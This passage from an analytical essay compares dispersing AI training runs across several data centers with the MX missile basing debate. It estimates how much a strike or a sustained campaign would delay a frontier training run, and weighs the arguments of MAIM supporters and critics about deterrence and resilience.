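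A mobile missile avoids the problem of a fixed target, but the MX weighed almost 100 tons, too heavy to move freely by road. The commission recommended developing a 15-ton missile with a single warhead. An attacker who did not know where the launchers were would have to bombard large areas, and could never destroy more than one American warhead with one hit. Launchers strong enough to withstand a nearby explosion could stay on military bases. Weaker ones would have to travel widely around the country even in peacetime. Soule and Davison had already warned that the public would probably not accept nuclear missiles on ordinary roads.

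The small missile could not be ready before the early 1990s. In the meantime, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces recommended putting 100 MX missiles in the existing silos, whose vulnerability had started the debate. This could be done quickly, and together with the first five years of work on the small missile, it would cost $19.9 billion, $3 billion less than Dense Pack. The commission also thought that canceling the MX would weaken the American position in arms control talks.

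It accepted the vulnerable silos because bombers and missiles protected each other. Missiles from Soviet submarines could reach American bomber bases more than 15 minutes before land-based Soviet missiles reached the silos. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the United States could fire its silo-based missiles after the bomber bases were hit but before the silos were. If it delayed the submarine attack so that both arrived together, most of the bombers on alert would already have taken off.

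Reagan accepted the plan in April and chose silos near Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming (Reagan Library, 1983). Even that program shrank, and the United States ended up with 50 missiles in vulnerable silos. It had set out to base 200 in a way that could survive an attack (Zwart, 2012). It never deployed the small mobile missile.

### The cost of adding a data center

MAIM borrows from nuclear deterrence in general, while the MX debate concerned the narrower problem of how to arrange targets so that enough of them survive. The studies from 1979 to 1983 dealt only with missiles, so the comparisons with data centers here extend their reasoning.

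The commission's main principle, to put less value in each target, applies well to data centers. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the buildings and racks would cost about $240 billion. If they were all on one campus, a single successful attack could disable all of them. If they were divided among 23 sites, the average site would be worth about $10 billion.

Adding a site is much more expensive than adding a shelter. The special network in that design would cost about $3.9 billion, including an estimated $3.5 billion for transceivers. Spread over the 22 sites beyond the first, that is nearly $180 million each. Suppose it costs an attacker $50 million to disable one site. The cost-exchange ratio is then

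180 / 50 = 3.6

and the attacker has a clear advantage. Low-communication training would eliminate nearly all the transceivers and cut the cost to about $19 million per added site, for a ratio of about 0.4. But the saving is worth only about 1.5 percent of the $240 billion. If infrequent synchronization made the chips even 2 percent less productive, the operator would lose more than it saved.

Money may also be the wrong measure. Carter's shelters were supposed to use up thousands of Soviet warheads, but no plausible number of large data centers could exhaust a major power's supply of missiles. The attacker's limit is more likely to be political. A state that would risk damaging one building in a rival's territory might not be willing to attack 23 places and face the retaliation. Covert saboteurs are limited by the need for access to each site, unless all the sites run software that they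 can corrupt from one place.

Against an attacker with such limits, even a little dispersal helps. A shelter system would have protected almost nothing until it was nearly complete, but a training run split equally between two sites can keep half its chips after one strike. The second site also does useful work from its first day, while the extra shelters would have stood empty. Because companies already want several sites for access to electricity, they may gain some protection without asking a community to accept construction that serves no other purpose.

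However, dispersing a training run makes active defense harder. In the MX shelter plan, antimissile weapons could ignore warheads headed for empty shelters and protect only the shelter with the missile. One successful interception would force the Soviet Union to attack all 23 shelters again. But every data center in a training run contains valuable chips, so a government would have to defend them all. Air defenses for one large campus might cost much less than equally good defenses for 23 sites.

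### What a surviving site is worth

About 100 MX missiles would have survived the attack that Air Force planners expected, and each would have been as powerful as before. Missile crews would still have needed an order to launch, but one short message would have been enough to give it. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces made communications with the president its first priority.

A training site depends on other sites much more than a missile depends on other missiles. In the 23-site ring, for example, losing two sites could leave only about half the chips able to work together. Decoupled DiLoCo reduces this dependence by letting a site continue alone for a while.

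The model itself is far easier to protect than a missile, because an AI developer can put a complete copy at every site. The Air Force could put each MX in only one shelter and had to disguise the other 22.

Dispersal also deters attack differently in the two cases. The United States could have retaliated with any surviving missiles, so even a partly successful attack might have been disastrous for the Soviet Union. A surviving training run cannot be used to retaliate in this way, so it deters an attack only if the attacker expects the delay to be too short to justify the consequences.

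### Hiding the run instead of the building

Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites, as the estimates for Huawei's Horinger site show. An operator would also gain little from building empty decoys, because they would be far more expensive than the MX's extra shelters. At Epoch AI's prices, the buildings for an average site in the 23-site design cost almost $4 billion, compared with $2.5 million for an extra MX shelter.

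A company might instead hide which of its campuses is training the important model. Suppose it has five similar campuses and the training run occupies one, while the others serve customers. An attacker without inside information would have to hit all five to be sure of stopping the run. If the attacker could tell after each strike whether it had succeeded, it would need three strikes on average. The other four would be doing real work, so they would not need special equipment to look busy.

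This protection, like that of the shelters, could disappear suddenly. An employee or an intruder in the company's network could reveal the location, and the company might never know. Secrecy would also conflict with the openness about data centers that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend. The MX planners partly resolved a similar conflict by designing shelters with panels that crews could open, so that Soviet satellites could confirm that each cluster contained no more than one missile. Outsiders would find it much harder to confirm what a data center was computing.

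### Attacks that continue

An MX missile had to survive only until its crew launched it. Some critics imagined the Soviet Union attacking the shelters, checking which ones remained and then attacking those. Medalia explains that supporters thought this unrealistic, partly because the United States could launch its surviving missiles between the two attacks.

A training run has no equivalent way out. It has to continue for weeks or months at sites that an attacker can inspect and hit again, as Iran did in Bahrain. Take the earlier example of a 90-day run that loses one of its four equal sites on day 30. If the attacker destroyed another site every 30 days, and the operator found no replacements, the run would complete

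30 + 22.5 + 15 + 7.5 = 75 days of work

by day 120, when it would lose its last site. The operator would still have the checkpoint, with 15 days of full-speed training left to do.

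## The cases compared: how far one strike sets a project back

Spreading a training run across several sites can keep it going after a strike, but it usually slows the run a little even if nobody attacks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely a strike is and how long a run on one campus would have to wait for replacement chips.

### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Distance between sites | Bandwidth between sites | Efficiency cost | Largest model shown | If a site is lost |
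|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campus (Llama 3, Meta's twelve-copy test) | None | None needed | None | Several trillion parameters | The run stops until the operator finds other chips |
| Gemini 2.5 | Not published; analysts infer 24 to 80 km | Not published | Not published separately; chips computed 93% of the time | Size not published | Software drops failed slices, but Google reports no loss of a site |
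| China Telecom's test | 120 km | 800 gigabits per second per wavelength | Under 5% | 175 billion parameters | The other site may hold only part of the model |
| Two distant sites (Nvidia's test, Microsoft's Fairwater) | 1,000 to 1,100 km | Up to 400 terabits per second across Microsoft's network | Under 4% in Nvidia's test | 340 billion parameters, in Nvidia's test | With Nvidia's software, the other site has a complete copy |
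| Epoch AI's 23-site design | 4,800 km around the ring | 6 petabits per second | Up to 5% | None; designed for 72 trillion parameters | At least 91% of the chips remain, if the software can re-form the ring |
| Covenant-72B | Spread over the internet | About 4 gigabits per second per participant | 5.5% of time spent waiting; effect on quality unknown | 72 billion parameters | The rest continue; participants came and went during the run |
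| Decoupled DiLoCo | Four American regions | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Almost none in speed; slight or no loss of quality | 12 billion parameters | The rest continue, if the syncer survives |

No published training run of a frontier-sized model has permanently lost a site. The test on three supercomputers lost whole sites but trained a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, and the Gemini 2.5 run lost only small slices that soon came back.

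The estimates below therefore assume that software that can handle small losses can also handle large ones. They also count each site as a separate target, which may overstate the protection gained from campuses only a few dozen kilometers apart.

### A formula for the setback

Suppose a run has r days of work left at full speed when a strike destroys a share f of its computing. The remaining chips work at a speed of 1 − f, so they need r/(1 − f) days to finish. The extra time is

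r/(1 − f) − r = r × f/(1 − f)

Adding the other two losses gives

setback = work rolled back + time stopped + r × f/(1 − f)

Here f is the share lost, whereas in the first section it was the share that survived.

The formula assumes that speed falls in proportion to the missing chips, that the surviving sites have a complete copy of the model and can still reach one another, that nobody attacks again, and that no replacements arrive before the run ends. If replacements instead restore full capacity after T days, while the run is still going, the last term becomes f × T. For example, replacing one of four sites after 30 days would limit that loss to 7.5 days.

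With off-site checkpoints, a strike rolls back between a few minutes and 31 hours of work. Training stops for minutes if elastic software works as intended, and perhaps for a few days if engineers have to restart the surviving sites by hand. The last term is therefore usually by far the largest for a dispersed run. For a single campus, f is 1 and the formula doesn't apply, because no chips are left to finish the work. The setback then depends on how soon a replacement is ready and how large it is.

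### A 100-day run struck at day 50

The table leaves out the rolled-back work and any short stop.

| What the strike destroys | Setback |
|---|---|
| One of eight equal sites | 7 days |
| One of four equal sites | 17 days |
| Two of four equal sites | 50 days |
| The only site, with a half-size replacement ready at once | 50 days |
| The only site, with a full-size replacement after six months | 180 days |

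The setback grows faster than the share of chips lost. Losing a quarter of the chips adds a third to the remaining time, and losing half doubles it. Dividing a run among four sites therefore gives most of the benefit, and going from four to eight saves only another 10 days.

Six months is a fairly optimistic wait for a replacement because it assumes that the operator has an empty building with enough power, although it is at the long end of the delivery times for Nvidia's GB300 racks. Rebuilding a destroyed gigawatt site, including its transformers, would take at least 15 months. However, the replacement site might be faster. If it had 1.8 times the computing power, in line with Epoch AI's finding that the largest site doubles every seven months, the last 50 days of work would take 28 days and the setback would fall to about 158 days.

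An operator that kept every checkpoint on its only campus would also lose the first 50 days of training, for a total of 230.

Sites of unequal size give much less protection. If Microsoft's Wisconsin site grows to 85 percent of the combined Fairwater computing power, losing Atlanta at day 50 would delay a run across both sites by about 9 days, and losing Wisconsin would delay it by 283 days. In the second case, the operator would do better to look for other chips than to finish the run at Atlanta alone.

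The delay also depends on when the strike comes. A four-site run loses 30 days if a strike destroys one site on day 10, but only about 3 if it comes on day 90. A single campus that has to wait for a replacement loses 180 days in both cases. A state that watches a rival's project and intervenes only when it is close to success can therefore delay a dispersed run only slightly, because little work remains. Once training is finished, copies of the model can survive anywhere.

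### When dispersal is worth the slower training

Suppose spreading a run over four sites adds 5 days. That is close to the overhead in Nvidia's test and in Epoch AI's design, and to the roughly 6 percent more computing that a 10-billion-parameter model needed with four DiLoCo learners. The run takes the extra 5 days whether or not anyone attacks.

Let p be the chance that a strike destroys one site during the run, and assume it is the same for both arrangements. The expected delays are equal when

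p × (setback on one campus) = 5 + p × 17

If the single campus would have to wait six months, p is 5 / (180 − 17), or about 3 percent. If a half-size replacement is ready at once, p is 5 / (50 − 17), or about 15 percent. In both cases, four sites give the shorter expected delay at any probability above p.

The threshold rises in proportion to the slowdown:

| Slowdown from dispersal | One of four sites lost, against a six-month wait | One of four sites lost, against a half-size replacement | Two of four sites lost, against a six-month wait |
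|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.6% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 5 days | 3% | 15% | 4% |
| 10 days | 6% | 30% | 8% |

If the attacker destroys two of the four sites, dispersal is never better than a half-size replacement on this measure, because the setback is 50 days in both cases. But an attacker that can destroy two sites might well destroy the replacement too.

More sites help only if they do not slow the run much more. With eight sites and the same 5-day slowdown, the thresholds are 2.9 and 12 percent. But in tests on a 2.4-billion-parameter model, eight DiLoCo learners needed about 25 percent more computing. If a frontier run needed that much more, the chance of a strike would have to exceed about 15 percent even against the six-month wait. Google's results with Decoupled DiLoCo suggest a smaller increase, but they also come from small models.

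The 15 percent threshold for the half-size replacement is probably too high, because an operator with that much spare computing could also use it after losing one of four sites, and would need only half of it to restore full speed. Preparing the spare machines might take one to four weeks, in which case a single campus would lose 57 to 78 days and a four-site run, working at three-quarters speed in the meantime, would lose 2 to 7 days. With those losses, the threshold falls to between 7 and 9 percent.

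Accidents differ from strikes because each extra site is another place where a fire can start. If each site has a 2 percent chance of being lost during the run, four sites have about an 8 percent chance of losing at least one. The expected loss with four sites is about 1.3 days, compared with 3.6 for a single campus facing a six-month wait, and the 2.3 days saved do not justify a 5-day slowdown.

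Nobody knows how likely a strike on a frontier run is, so the thresholds cannot settle whether a company should disperse. They are more useful for ruling out dispersal. For example, a company that puts the chance of a strike at one in a thousand should not accept even a one-day slowdown for protection alone. The thresholds do not apply to a company that needs several sites for their electricity, because it would accept the slowdown anyway.

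An operator might also care about more than the average delay. A company can plan for a known delay of five days, but a 180-day stop could make it lose its lead, customers or funding. A cautious company might therefore disperse even when the chance of a strike is below the threshold.

### Several sites at once

An attacker willing to destroy one site may destroy others too. The next table assumes that replacements for all the lost sites arrive after six months.

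| Sites destroyed, out of four | Computing left | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 17 days |
| Two | 50% | 50 days |
| Three | 25% | 135 days |
| Four | None | 180 days |

Four sites are hardly better than one if an attacker strikes all four and each strike is likely to succeed. If each strike has an 80 percent chance of destroying its site, the average setback is 137 days with four sites and 144 with a single campus. If the chance is 50 percent, the averages are 68 days with four sites and 90 with one.

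Dispersal therefore helps mostly if the attacker can't or won't strike that many sites. Both are plausible between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response even to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data center to be worse.

The 2026 Iran war is a reason not to rely on this restraint. Iran hit several Amazon sites within days. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps then published a list of dozens of facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. But the war had already begun when Iran struck, so dispersal is still likely to protect a run better in a tense peace than in open conflict.

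Some attacks would also affect every site at once. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, includes among the options a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage grids and electronics across the continent and set AI back by years. Delaney considers this one of the least likely. Only sites on another continent would help against it.

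An attacker is more likely to get around dispersal by covertly sabotaging the software, because corrupted parameters set a run back by the same number of days whether it uses one site or 23.

### Strikes that continue

Losing one of four sites every 30 days was just enough to stop the 90-day run in the earlier example. For the 100-day run, suppose an attacker destroys one of four sites on day 50 and another every T days, and the operator finds no replacements. Before losing its last site, the run can complete

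T × (3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 1.5 × T days of work

If an attacker destroys one site every T days, a run on N equal sites can complete T × (N − 1)/2 days of work after the first strike. A run with 50 days of work left therefore finishes only if the strikes are at least about 33 days apart for four sites, 14 days for eight sites, or four and a half days for 23 sites. A run that only just finishes takes 100 days to do those 50 days of work, so the strikes set it back 50 days.

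Protection against a sustained campaign is a stronger reason to have many sites than protection against a single strike. Going from four sites to eight saves only 10 days after one strike, but it more than doubles the pace of strikes a sustained campaign would need. The calculation assumes that the surviving sites can always work together, which a simple ring of 23 sites would not guarantee.

A single campus does badly against repeated strikes. After waiting six months for a replacement, the operator still has 50 days of training to do at a site the attacker may already have found. If a second strike destroys that site, the operator must wait another six months.

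### Would dispersal defeat sabotage?

Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree about how much an attack could delay a project, and governments may have to take a position. In September, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that a former national security official wants the United States to consider strikes on Chinese data centers.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would succeed reliably. They argue that a country can rebuild destroyed data centers, move a training run to other facilities, or use decentralized training so that the project does not depend on any one site. A state that cannot count on sabotage working will struggle to threaten it convincingly.

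Rebuilding is slow enough that the attacker would probably consider the strike a success. Moving to a half-size replacement limits the setback to 50–78 days, but only if the project can take that many chips from other work. Continuing on three of four sites sets the project back 17 days, so decentralized training is the strongest of the three arguments. It also has the least evidence at frontier scale, at least for training that survives the permanent loss of a site.

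Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that AI projects are vulnerable now and that protecting them would be slow and costly. Data centers are too large and hot to build underground easily, many companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years. They write that defending against all of this would "trade off heavily with competitiveness."

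They put no number on that cost, but it looks modest for dispersal alone. A slowdown of 5 days in 100 is small compared with the roughly six months by which Wildeford and Delaney thought China trailed the United States. The network in Epoch AI's design would add less than 2 percent to the price of the buildings and racks. Underground sites, missile defenses and much better security could cost far more. Dispersal is also no substitute for security against spies and hackers.

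Hendrycks and Khoja's argument about time is stronger. A company cannot obtain several large sites, lay fiber between them and test elastic software in the middle of a crisis. Their point about supply chains also supports dispersal, because a chip blockade makes a lost campus harder to replace. If the wait for a replacement grew from six months to two years, dispersal would be worth a 5-day slowdown once the chance of a strike exceeded 0.7 percent.

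They also think that a state that hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions, giving its rivals grounds to escalate. Dispersal is a poor signal of hostile intent. A company with four sites may be preparing for an attack or may just need the electricity, and satellite images would look the same in either case.

States could also agree to limit dispersal. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, someone writing as a co-author of the MAIM proposal suggests that states might choose to keep their computing centralized so that they stay vulnerable to one another. Each state would then be accepting a setback of perhaps 180 days from one strike instead of 17, and would want to be sure that its rival had done the same.

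### Delay or denial

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would delay an AI project but not stop it. Developers can return to an earlier version of a corrupted model, and an attack is unlikely to reach all the hardware if different organizations run it. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games he had seen, neither cyberattacks nor missile strikes halted AI development.

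Destroying 11 percent of the chips at day 50 would delay the 100-day run by about 6 days, provided that the software could work around the damage. Every other example here also ends in a delay, except for repeated strikes that destroy sites faster than the run can finish. Calling all of these "delays" hides how much their length depends on the arrangement of the sites, since one lasts 6 days and another 180. War games are weak evidence about the length of a delay, because the players have to assume how much damage an attack does.

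Abecassis thinks that delay alone would not deter a state that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to bring it world dominance. Attackers would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is much more dangerous. Dispersal strengthens this argument, because if a strike on one site sets a project back 17 days, a state that wants to do its rival serious harm has to hit more sites or something else the rival values.

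Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American policy institute, who write that a state gains little by giving in to a threat of sabotage, since stopping its program voluntarily would leave it about as badly off as losing the program to an attack. On the figures here, stopping would leave it much worse off. A project that carries on and loses one of four sites is 17 days late, and even a destroyed campus may delay it by only half a year. A state that cares only about finishing would take the risk, unless it expected further attacks or a wider war.

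Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a state determined to continue. A small attack can show that the attacker is serious and leave time to negotiate before a larger one. A strike that sets a project back only 17 days might be enough for that purpose, though a state that loses a multibillion-dollar building may not take it as a warning.

### One run or a whole country

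Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates another of RAND's objections, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This is a reasonable objection to a plan for disabling a country's whole AI industry, but interrupting a single training run would not take hundreds of strikes, because the run occupies one site in the most common arrangement and 23 in the most dispersed design considered here.

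The larger number matters afterward, because keeping the project from moving elsewhere would also require destroying the other clusters that could take over the run. These include rival companies' clusters if the government could requisition them. Mazarr is therefore right that stopping a determined country would take a very large attack, but its leading project may still be exposed to a small one, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue.

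Delaney's review counts Chinese sabotage as effective if it delays American AI development by at least six months. It estimates a 70 percent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it then attacks effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25 percent that all three happen and slow AI by at least six months.

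One strike on a single campus would just achieve a six-month delay if no replacement were available sooner. To delay a four-site run that long, the attacker would have to destroy all four sites. Even then, only one project would be delayed. If another company were two months behind, the country would lose about two months. Delaney accepts that distributed training could let the United States keep going, but adds that computing is currently very centralized and that the time spent defending it might let China catch up.

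How much a short delay matters depends on how quickly AI improves. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that once AI systems do all the research on their successors, reaching superintelligence would still take months to years. In that case, a 17-day setback would change little. Abecassis thinks superintelligence could arrive too fast for rivals to respond, in which case 17 days might decide who gets there first. Research done by AI systems would also be easier to disperse than a training run, since systems working on separate experiments do not need to exchange gradients. Destroying a site would stop only the systems running there.

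### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States promise not to attack China's AI industry and make its own hard to disable, through measures such as dispersing, concealing and hardening facilities and adding spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend greater resilience, modeled on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. In this view, a country that expects to survive an attack has less reason to strike first, and its rival has less to gain by attacking it.

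The estimates support the claim that dispersal can reduce what an attacker gains from one strike. It is less certain that dispersal also makes states feel safer. If China expected that a limited attack would no longer slow the United States once the new sites were ready, it might attack before then or plan a larger attack from the start.

Concealment adds to this risk. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) warns that spreading AI development over many laboratories and worksites makes it harder for rivals to track, so they may miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat. Arnold is writing about research in general, but the same problem applies to a training run that moves between ordinary-looking data centers.
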